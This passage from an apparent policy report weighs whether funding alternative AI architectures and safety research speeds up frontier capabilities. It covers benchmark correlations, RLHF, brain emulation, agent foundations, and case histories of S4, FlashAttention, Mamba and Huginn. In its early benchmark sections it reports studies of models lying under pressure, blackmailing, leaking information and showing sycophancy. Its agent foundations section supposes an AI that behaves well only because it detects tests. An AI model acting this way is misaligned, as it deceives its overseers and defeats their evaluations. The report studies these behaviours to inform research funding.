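*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, separates honesty from knowledge. It gives a model a task that encourages it to say something false, such as writing a press statement for a client who would benefit from a false claim. It then asks the model about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what it believes, and counts a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. "Truthfulness" would therefore be a bad heading for a funding programme, because it covers both accuracy, which improves with scale, and honesty, which doesn't.

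Other groups' work supports the general point, but the exact numbers are much less stable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less inclined to misbehave than most models with higher quality ratings.

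*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, and compared the results with the models' scores on two knowledge tests. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores tended to behave worse (the correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44). With more models added, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16, a change small enough to be chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14.

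An apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks also disappeared when more models were included. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models and 0.02 among 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. This is a serious problem for assessing a new architecture, because at first only a handful of models may use it.

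Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved quite differently depending on their developer, which fits the view that developers' training choices matter a great deal. A funder that wants better-behaved models may therefore be able to get them without a new architecture, though this doesn't show that architecture is unimportant.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for its main analysis. Capability tests labelled "knowledge" and "reasoning" ranked the models in much the same order, but safety tests that shared a label often ranked them differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, though the relationship with capability was strongly negative for privacy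 and unsafe behaviour.

BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. A ministry that funded work to reduce bias and measured it with BBQ could end up funding better reasoning instead.

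Refusing harmful requests is more clearly separate from capability, but Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same pattern in an analysis of eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. Three separate abilities accounted for 77% of the variation in the scores, compared with 47% for a single "safety" ability. A proposal that promises to improve "safety" should therefore name the behaviour it targets and the test it will use.

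### Whole brain emulation

Researchers can't use benchmarks to settle disputes over research that has yet to produce a working system, and whole brain emulation is the most extreme case. It would involve scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Supporters hope that the copy would have that person's values, which would avoid having to give an AI good values from scratch. People also have far more experience judging one another's characters than judging language models.

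To turn a brain scan into a working simulation, researchers have to learn how groups of neurons process information. AI developers could use some of that knowledge long before anyone had emulated a whole brain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first. Such a system could have powerful mechanisms borrowed from the brain without any particular person's values.

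Somebody who favoured emulation might want to speed up nanotechnology, even though Bostrom otherwise wanted it to arrive late. As Nielsen recounts, Bostrom argued in an earlier paper, from 2002, that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. The main possible exception was if it mattered that superintelligence came from "uploading", another name for emulation, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

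Suppose an emulation programme had a 10% chance of producing an emulation before other advanced AI, and a 30% chance of giving AI developers a useful brain mechanism first. The programme would then be worthwhile only if the benefit of an emulation were more than three times the harm of the mechanism. These probabilities are invented, but supporters of emulation need to explain why researchers would emulate a whole brain before AI developers could use what they had learned about its parts.

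Events since 2014 have weakened the arguments both for and against brain emulation research. The leading AI systems are transformers, which became highly capable without brain scans. Emulation has probably lost most of its chance of coming first, and its spillover may matter less because developers have another successful way to make progress. Brain mapping has advanced, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a working copy would require much more than a wiring map.

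### Brain-like AI and the question of what to publish

Brain-like AI would use the brain's learning methods without copying any particular person. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies this possibility, divides the brain roughly into two systems. One learns from experience and builds a model of the world, and he places much of it in the cortex. The other, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, including hunger, curiosity and concern for other people.

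Byrnes thinks somebody may build brain-like AI whether or not safety researchers help, so it would be valuable to know beforehand what kind of drives would make it care about people. He uses this reasoning to decide what to publish. Work on social instincts might show a developer how to make a brain-like system safer and would do little to help anyone build one. A detailed account of how the cortex learns could help a developer build the system itself, so publishing it calls for much more caution.

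Suppose a neuroscientist discovers both how infants come to enjoy other people's smiles and a rule that lets the cortex learn a new object from one example. Under Byrnes's division, she could publish her work on smiles and think hard before publishing the learning rule. A funder could likewise support the first project and leave the second to others.

*Safetywashing* offers some indirect support for this. Knowledge of moral norms rose with capability, while tests of behaviour, including sycophancy and power-seeking in text-based games, correlated negatively with it. So it seems that a system can get better at understanding people without becoming more inclined to treat them well. Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguished moral knowledge from moral behaviour, but warned against relying on the distinction without testing each benchmark.

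Research on innate drives that is meant to improve safety could also advance capabilities by uncovering a better training signal. Curiosity is an innate drive, and rewarding an AI for exploring new situations can help it learn faster. A social drive might make a system pay closer attention to people and learn more from them.

Little later evidence supports or contradicts Byrnes's division. No frontier developer has announced a model based on a learning rule recovered from the cortex, and nobody has shown that an artificial version of human social instincts makes a large model kinder. The division is still more useful than the label "brain-like AI" to a reviewer, who can use it to distinguish two neuroscience projects that would otherwise look alike.

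### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research into how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. It includes problems that ordinary decision theory handles badly, such as how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, or predict what it will do after rewriting its own program. It also covers corrigibility, which is a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off.

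Soares and Fallenstein argued for this research in an agenda that Nielsen quotes, on the grounds that testing may not be enough for a system smarter than its makers. They argued that a system that merely seems to meet the challenges "will not suffice", and that people also need a theory explaining why they can be confident in it. If an AI behaved well in a million tests because it detected that they were tests, another million would not help much, but a theory of how such agents make decisions might reveal the problem.

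The same theory could also help someone build a better agent. MIRI, where this research began, took that possibility seriously when it adopted its secrecy rule in 2018.

Ren and colleagues object instead that abstract arguments from alignment theory have been a poor guide to research on deep learning, and they think measurement should replace them. They still credit early conceptual work with the useful idea of corrigibility in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. Defenders of agent foundations can add that a correlation between benchmarks covers only existing systems, whereas the theory is about systems that nobody can test yet.

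So far, there is little evidence for either the hope or the fear. Frontier developers don't appear to rely on the field's theorems to control their models or to make them more capable. MIRI's related search for an alternative to gradient descent also ended without a breakthrough that could have spilled over into frontier AI. The main attraction for a funder is the low cost, since the work requires only salaries for a few mathematicians and very little computing power. The main drawback is that reviewers can't compare theorems by benchmark score, as they usually would, and have to guess what each one might lead to.

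### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method, not an architecture, but it is a relevant precedent. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it became part of the most successful AI product of its time.

In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The architecture can stay the same throughout.

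Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended this work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people evaluating what it does, and that somebody therefore had to learn how to train models on human judgements and find out where this fails. He claims only that his own work from 2017 to 2020 was justified, not that all RLHF research is good for safety.

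Christiano gave two main reasons for thinking the spillover was small. First, imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples written by people, worked nearly as well for the products of the time. Second, safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so they probably caused only a small share of its progress.

A critic who replied to the post found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The critic saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's success had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment. Reuters reported an estimate at the time that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

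The two sides tried to settle the matter by comparing models. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3 trained on good examples and a later version trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the later version might also have had better training data. Some attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its free and convenient chat window. The critic replied by citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that it seemed commercially useless. It might have been trained without RLHF, but this was a guess.

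They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same work. Christiano pointed to John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT. He said Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial use.

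Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano claimed, then his work achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". This is a fair answer, but it applies equally to harm. If an earlier start helped safety researchers learn from RLHF, it may also have helped companies sell chatbots sooner.

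Christiano's critic estimated that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring artificial general intelligence one or two weeks closer, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought money attracted by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives roughly three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance of a much larger effect, through a race between companies.

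Hendrycks and Mazeika foresaw part of this in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They warned that training a model on users' preferences could make it more capable in general, because "users prefer smarter models". *Safetywashing* later found that scores for human preference rose with capability on two tests, while sycophancy got worse. The warning and the results make it hard to describe RLHF as purely a safety technique, but they don't show how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, or how much sooner ChatGPT arrived because of safety researchers.

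Well-informed people still disagreed about the size of RLHF's effect after the product had reached millions of users, so a government reviewer is unlikely to estimate a new architecture's effect accurately from a proposal. The direction of the effect was easier to predict, because RLHF made models more useful to ordinary customers. A grant for an architecture that would do the same deserves at least as much suspicion.

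### Nielsen's objection and neurosymbolic AI

Nielsen has a more basic objection to sorting technologies in advance. He finds that thoughtful, well-informed people often think the right classification is obvious but give opposite answers. For example, some people tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help humans keep up with advanced AI. Others say they are obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence people's minds.

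People also disagree about missile shields. A shield protects a country against attack, but it also makes it safer for that country to strike first, because it reduces the damage from retaliation. Some people see climate engineering as a defence against global warming, while Bostrom has included forms of it that would let individuals drastically change the climate in a list of technologies nobody should develop. Even vaccines can help an attacker that has immunised its own side, although Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk overall.

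Fashion may also affect which technologies people consider safe. Nielsen suspects that Bostrom's 2002 paper treated superintelligence as protection against nanotechnology partly because nanotechnology was a public worry at the time. Twenty years later, people worried more about superintelligence than nanotechnology, and many had reversed their classifications. A ministry's list of safe technologies could therefore go out of date before a ten-year programme ends.

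Neurosymbolic AI is a good test of this objection. One reviewer might call it defensive because a symbolic checker can reject a wrong answer and give a reason that people can inspect. A Guaranteed Safe AI system would depend on such a checker. Another might call it offensive because adding logic and search to a neural network could make the network much better at planning, one of the abilities that make AI agents dangerous.

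Part of this disagreement disappears when reviewers look at actual projects. One team might build a program that checks hospital prescriptions against rules on doses and drug interactions. A frontier developer would gain little from those rules, and the program would catch errors whether a doctor or an AI had written the prescription. Another team might train a general-purpose language model on millions of problems, with a symbolic checker marking each answer. Both teams can call their work neurosymbolic, but the spillover from the second project could be much larger.

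A funder can test the training project cheaply. The team trains two copies of a small model with the same amount of computation, but gives only one copy feedback from the checker. The team then tests both on tasks that have no checker, such as diagnosing a fault from a written description. Suppose the copy trained without feedback solves 38% of these tasks. If the copy trained with feedback solves 40%, it has mostly learned to satisfy the checker. If it solves 55%, the feedback has improved its general reasoning, and a frontier developer would want the method.

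The two reviewers could accept the 55% figure and still draw opposite conclusions, because one expects better reasoning to help defenders and the other expects it to help attackers. The result might also change with larger models, as the benchmark correlations did. Nielsen advises having people with different backgrounds reassess such technologies independently and regularly, and he wonders whether prediction markets could help. For architecture research, that would mean repeating the tests before each new stage of funding and including reviewers who disagreed at the start.

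The verdicts in the table are provisional. They apply to typical projects in each area, and a particular grant could deserve a different one.

| Area | Present verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Unlikely to arrive before other advanced AI, so both the benefit and the spillover look small | A working emulation of a small animal would make it more promising; a frontier model that used a mechanism from a brain map would make it more worrying |
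| Brain-like AI: innate drives | Probably good for safety, but untested | Models with artificial social drives turn out no kinder than others, or the drives mainly help them learn faster |
| Brain-like AI: learning rules | Risky to publish | The rules work no better than existing training methods when developers scale them up |
| Agent foundations | Cheap, with little sign yet of either benefit or spillover | Developers use a theorem to control a real system, or derive a more efficient agent from one |
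| RLHF (a training method, included as a precedent) | Useful to companies, with a disputed effect on the pace of AI | A controlled comparison shows that training on good examples would have produced an equally successful chatbot |
| Neurosymbolic AI | Favourable for narrow checkers, doubtful for training general-purpose models | Training with a checker fails to improve performance on tasks without one, or narrow checkers turn out to be easy to reuse for general training |
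| State-space models | Attractive to frontier developers, with an unproven safety benefit | They rarely make the same dangerous errors as transformers trained on similar data, or their savings disappear in large models |

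## Whether publicly funded architecture research has reached frontier systems

Some publicly funded architecture research is now several years old, so we can trace individual papers from their funders towards their users and don't have to rely on proposals alone to judge what the research does for frontier developers.

The best-documented example began in computer scientist Christopher Ré's group at Stanford University. Between 2021 and 2023, current and former members of the group published three designs that could replace attention (S4, H3 and Mamba) and a faster way to compute attention (FlashAttention). Acknowledgements usually show who funded such work, but it is much harder to find out who used it, because a company can adopt a published method without telling anyone.

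### S4 made state-space models practical

By 2021, researchers knew how to make a state-space model retain information from a long input. This depends largely on the matrix A, which determines what is kept from the old state at each step. One early model that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time identified 60% of them with a random A and 98% with a specially derived matrix called HiPPO.

Updating that memory took a lot of computation. If the state contains N numbers, multiplying it by A takes about N² operations per token. The usual shortcut is to convert A to a diagonal form, so that each number in the state changes independently and a step takes only N operations. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) proved in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* that this shortcut fails for HiPPO, because the conversion involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3). For a state of 60 numbers,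 that is about 10²⁴, and ordinary computer arithmetic would lose the small differences the answer depends on.

The S4 model splits the matrix into a part that converts safely and a simple correction that a standard algebraic identity can handle. For an input of L tokens, the number of operations then grows roughly with N + L, whereas the previous version needed N²L. S4 ran up to 30 times faster than that version and used up to 400 times less memory.

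S4 also came close to a transformer of similar size on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 20.95, compared with 20.51 for the transformer (lower is better), but S4 generated text 60 times as fast. It was the first model to do better than chance on Path-X, which tests whether a model can tell if a path joins two points in a picture given as a string of 16,384 pixels.

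The acknowledgements list three American public funders: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research. They also list foundations and about twenty companies, including Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. The NIH money went to a biomedical technology centre called Mobilize. The NSF and Navy grants had titles such as "Beyond Sparsity", "Volume to Velocity" and "Unifying Weak Supervision".

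None of these titles mentions an alternative to the transformer. A government that closed its programmes for new architectures but kept funding biomedical computing and general machine learning would probably still have provided this money.

### FlashAttention made the transformer faster

The group's next major result helped transformers, the design that S4 was meant to rival. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) based *FlashAttention* on the observation that chips often spend more time moving numbers than calculating with them. A GPU has a small amount of very fast memory next to its processors and a large amount of slower memory further away. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, the fast memory moves data roughly ten times as quickly as the slower memory.

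Ordinary attention writes the whole table of n² scores to the slow memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to add up the values. Earlier researchers had tried to speed up attention with approximations that needed less arithmetic. According to *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, this often saved little time because memory traffic was the main limit.

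FlashAttention never stores the full table. It loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, computes their scores against a block of queries, and adds the outcome to a running result. Softmax divides each token's score by a total over all tokens, which isn't available until the chip reaches the last block, so the algorithm keeps a running total and rescales its earlier work. If the terms in the first block add up to 10 and those in the second to 30, the first block's output counts for 10/40 of the result and the second's for 30/40, exactly as if the chip had processed both blocks together.

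During training, the algorithm also recalculates some numbers instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than ordinary attention. For one GPT-2 model, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but traffic to the slow memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

FlashAttention increased the number of operations in attention by 13%, so a grant reviewer who measured efficiency by counting operations would have concluded that it made attention less efficient. A law that sets its limits in training operations would not account for the gain either.

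The benefit for a whole training run depended on what the user had before.

| Model | Software used for comparison | Its training time | Time with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face's standard version | 9.5 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 small | NVIDIA's Megatron | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| BERT-large | NVIDIA's record-setting version | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes |

Frontier developers employ engineers who optimise this kind of software, so on short texts they probably saved closer to what the table's lower rows show than to what the first row shows. The method helps more with long inputs. With it, a GPT-2 model that read 4,000 tokens at a time trained faster (in 3.6 days) and predicted text better than one that read 1,000 tokens at a time and was trained with Megatron.

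FlashAttention also weakened part of the case for switching to S4. Seven months after S4 did better than chance on Path-X, Dao and colleagues reported the first transformer to do so, with 61.4% accuracy. S4 remained well ahead on that test, but developers who wanted longer inputs could now get them without changing architecture. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes the FlashAttention family as computing exact attention at speeds competitive with approximate methods.

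The funders were largely the same as for S4, plus the Army Research Laboratory and a Department of Defense fellowship programme. The work was also useful to the biomedical funder. A model's score for labelling a patient's hospital notes rose from 52.8 to 57.1 when it could read 16,000 tokens of them instead of 512.

Companies contributed knowledge as well as money to the university research, and knowledge from that research then passed back to companies. Dao and colleagues built on NVIDIA code and thank Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, the Google researchers who had already shown how to compute exact attention with far less memory.

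OpenAI credits Stanford's FlashAttention paper in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two transformers that anyone can download. The model card also cites Google's papers on the transformer and on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, so FlashAttention was one contribution among many. The two gpt-oss models were not OpenAI's most capable, and the citation doesn't show how much time FlashAttention saved the company. But FlashAttention makes a model's output cheaper to produce without changing it, so frontier developers probably use it or something like it.

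FlashAttention is the clearest spillover from the Stanford work. It strengthened the transformer, which left developers with less reason to look for a substitute, in the terms of differential technology development.

### H3 borrowed a test from interpretability

S4 was fast but worse than a transformer at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to look for the reason. In the "induction head" test, a special symbol appears somewhere in a random string and again at the end, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. The associative recall test is similar but involves several pairs. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

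The induction-head test came from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had found that transformers contain parts, called induction heads, that complete patterns of this kind. They argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input. Safety researchers value interpretability because it may let people check what a model is doing, but here the designers of a rival architecture used it to learn what their models lacked.

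The H3 layer combines two state-space models, one that keeps a short record of the latest tokens and one that can hold a token for the rest of the text. It multiplies their outputs, which lets one act as a gate for the other. In the example above, when the 2 arrives, the short record contains the "a" that came just before it, so the gate lets the 2 into the longer memory. When "a" appears again at the end, another gate lets the 2 out.

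The table gives the results for H3, two older state-space designs and a transformer. The tests used two-layer models, and the perplexity scores come from 12-layer models trained on the same amount of web text. In the hybrids, two of the 12 layers use attention.

| Design | Induction head | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
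| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

The interpretability finding shaped H3, which performed much better than older designs when none of them used attention layers. But the hybrid results suggest that the finding mattered less to a developer willing to keep some attention. Gated State Spaces failed both tests on its own, yet with two attention layers it beat the transformer and was only 0.2 points behind the H3 hybrid. Fu and colleagues took the other test, associative recall, from work on neural-network memory published in 2016, rather than from interpretability research.

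This is a modest example of a capabilities externality. It also supports the critics' view that developers can take one useful part of a new design, since the best model in the comparison was a hybrid of a transformer and an alternative architecture.

The group then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4, against 5.7 for a GPT-Neo transformer of the same size trained on the same collection of text. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. The public funders were again NIH, NSF, the Army and Navy research bodies and the Defense Department's fellowship programme, and a start-up called Together Computer provided some of the computing.

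### Mamba and the funders it doesn't name

Albert Gu, who had led the work on S4, then moved to Carnegie Mellon, and Tri Dao, who had led FlashAttention, moved to Princeton. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) addressed a weakness in all the earlier state-space models. These models used the same matrices for every token, so they couldn't store a name while ignoring the filler around it.

Mamba computes some of its settings from the current token. The most important is the step size, Δ. The larger Δ is, the more of the old state the new token replaces. A model with about 350 million parameters had a perplexity of 10.93 when the settings were fixed. Perplexity fell to 8.71 when Δ and two other settings, B and C, all depended on the token.

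Because Mamba's matrices change, a computer can't treat the whole text as one large calculation, which is how S4, with its fixed matrices, trains quickly. Gu and Dao recovered the speed by applying the idea behind Dao's FlashAttention. They wrote software that keeps the large intermediate state in the GPU's fast memory. For texts of more than about 2,000 tokens, Mamba's central operation ran faster than FlashAttention-2, the improved version of Dao's method.

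The largest Mamba model averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and reading tests. Pythia transformers trained on the same data averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at more than twice the size. Mamba also generated text four to five times as fast. Gu and Dao cautioned that they had tested only small models and that nobody yet knew whether the advantage would last at larger sizes.

The Mamba paper thanks three colleagues and names no funder. However, Mamba extends S4, bases its block design partly on H3, and reuses the induction-head test, and public money supported all of that earlier work. A search of acknowledgements for publicly funded architectures would therefore miss Mamba, the best-known result of this line of research. It makes more sense to trace the funding of the whole line than of each paper.

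Companies have built commercial models with Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both released in 2025, include hybrids that combine many Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers. IBM was one of the companies that had supported the Stanford group. Neither model family is among the most capable general-purpose systems, so they don't show that Mamba has reached the frontier.

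### A looped model from a government supercomputer

Public support is easier to see for recurrent depth, the technique that OpenAI reportedly used in part of GPT-6 Astra. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped transformer called Huginn on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, they write that an award of computer time from the US Department of Energy made the project possible. The main run used 4,096 GPUs in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours, or at most about a million GPU-hours. That is half the annual amount that EPSRC guaranteed its planned British lab.

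Huginn has eight layers. Two prepare the text, four form a block that the model can repeat, and two turn the result into a prediction. With r repetitions, a token passes through

2 + 4r + 2

layers, which is 132 when r is 32. During training, the team chose the number of repetitions at random for each batch, so that users could later pick how much computation to spend on a question.

To isolate the effect of looping, the team trained an otherwise identical model that passed through the block only once. After training on the same amount of text, the single-pass model solved about 2% of a set of school mathematics problems and the looped model about 10%. On science questions that mainly require recall, the single-pass model scored 73% and the looped model 81%, a similar gain in points but a far smaller one in proportion. By the end of its training, Huginn solved between 35% and 42% of the mathematics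 problems, depending on how strictly the team marked the answers, but it solved none when it used its block only once.

The comparison with the twin doesn't show that looping saves computation, because Huginn used far more computation than its twin. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, but training it took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary model with 32 billion. It also did worse on the mathematics problems than OLMo 2, an open transformer with twice as many parameters and five times as much training text.

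The paper could still save another developer money, because it describes two failed attempts. In one, the model came to represent every token in the same way. In the other, it learned to make no use of its loops, so 32 repetitions worked no better than one. The team explains which changes fixed these problems, and it published its code, its training data and several intermediate versions of the model. Supporters of national programmes count on outsiders not knowing which experiments failed, but this paper made its failures public.

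Other researchers have taken up the work. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) presents Huginn as a demonstration of the approach at scale, but warns that each extra loop adds delay and, in standard software, uses more memory. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites Huginn alongside several later looped models.

The connection to OpenAI is much weaker. Huginn appeared 19 months before Astra, early enough for OpenAI to have learned from it, and both use the term "recurrent depth". But Geiping and colleagues trace the idea to the "universal transformer", which Dehghani and colleagues, most of them at Google, published in 2019, and they note that researchers have rediscovered recurrence in every decade. OpenAI could have started from any of this work or from its own. Because the company has not explained where its design came from, Astra is evidence that frontier developers want such techniques, but not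 that the Department of Energy paid for one.

The team's other funders include NSF, the Office of Naval Research, the defence agency DARPA, an NSF institute for trustworthy AI, Amazon, Capital One and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps to pay for LawZero, so it has supported both a prominent attempt to make AI safer and a design that could make AI reasoning harder to read.

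### A neurosymbolic comparison

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the neurosymbolic work with the clearest public funding. Its former leader, David Dalrymple, wanted frontier companies to use its toolkit, but evidence of spillover would require a company to report that it had used the toolkit and, ideally, what it had gained.

There is firmer evidence that a frontier developer relies on an older kind of symbolic tool that it didn't create. Google DeepMind reported in a scientific journal that it trained AlphaProof, its system for Olympiad mathematics, on feedback from a proof checker called Lean.

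Lean is nevertheless a poor example of government-funded research reaching a frontier developer. It began at Microsoft Research, and its large library of checked mathematics comes from a worldwide community of volunteers, many of whom work at universities. Public money surely paid some of their salaries, but mostly to do mathematics, and no funder paid for the library as AI research. Lean's use is better documented than FlashAttention's, but its public funding is harder to identify because it is spread over hundreds of people.

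### The limits of case histories

All of these histories concern work that people noticed. Suppose governments funded 200 architecture projects and frontier developers adopted results from three. The adoption rate would be 1.5%, but an account of only those three would make spillover look almost inevitable. The rate could also mislead, because if one of the three saved as much time as FlashAttention, it might matter more than the other 199 projects together.

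Dividing the credit between public and private funders is also hard. S4, FlashAttention and H3 differ in purpose, yet their acknowledgements repeat many of the same grant numbers, which suggests that the group was crediting its general funding rather than money for a particular paper. The lists also don't give amounts. Public money may have been decisive if it paid a doctoral student's salary while a company provided some cloud computing, but the company's support could equally have been the decisive part.

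Several of the companies on these lists develop AI. Google and Facebook, for example, were members of a Stanford research project that supported FlashAttention and H3. These companies may have learned of the results early, and their contributions alone might have been enough to produce them.

Because outsiders can't inspect closed models, the known cases of use come mainly from developers that choose to publish, and these often aren't the ones with the most capable systems. Anyone who downloads an open model can see whether it contains state-space layers, but not whether its developer used FlashAttention, which changes how a computer does the calculation and not the model itself.

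A better record would begin with the grants and include projects that failed. For every project in an area, the funder would list the grant amount, what it paid for, who else contributed, and which papers, code and people came out of the project. The funder would follow each project for perhaps ten years, because S4 took about four years to get from a university paper to the commercial hybrids of 2025. It would also follow later papers by the same researchers, to avoid missing cases like Mamba.

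The other half would have to come from the developers. They could tell a government testing institute, in confidence, which outside methods they used in each major model, when they adopted each one and where they first learned of it. They could also report how much each method helped. Companies often test a component by training one small model with it and another without it, so they may already have many of these figures.

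An institute with both sets of records could work out what share of grants reached frontier systems and how much computation they saved in those systems. If funders also tracked the applications they had narrowly rejected, the institute could begin to estimate how many of the results would have appeared without the funding. SPRIND has only ten teams to follow and UKRI only two labs, so both funders could start keeping their set of records before deciding on the next round of payments.

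## How much sooner a funded breakthrough would bring frontier advances

Nobody yet keeps records that show how far a grant speeds up frontier AI, so any estimate has to come from rougher evidence. The speedup depends on how much computation the new method would save a frontier developer, and on additionality, the share of the result that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the grant. For example, a method that cuts computation tenfold would change little if three companies were about to discover it anyway.

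### How much progress comes from better methods

AI models improve because developers use more computation and because they use it more efficiently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated these two effects for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They let each unit of size and text count for more every year, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the data. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (plausibly 5 to 14), a gain of nearly threefold a year. Growth in computation contributed more to the overall improvement than these efficiency gains did.

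That study stops before most of today's models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 newer and older models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They described a model's capability C as

C = s·ln F + b

where F is the computation used in training, s is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find s, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, since those models share a training recipe. It averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But one Llama family gave a factor of four and another gave 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

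Other estimates are mostly similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that progress shared across the industry multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.22, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Anson Ho reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

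The estimates agree on roughly threefold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several of them measure different things, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for that figure. Some measure the cost of training a model, while the one based on prices measures the cost of running it, which a developer can cut by training a small model to imitate a large one.

"Algorithmic" progress also includes better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. At their largest budget, the newest text cut the computation needed twelvefold, while the newest design cut it only 3.7-fold. That budget was less than a millionth of what GPT-4 used, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that design hardly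 mattered. They think many design changes were valuable because they made much larger training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

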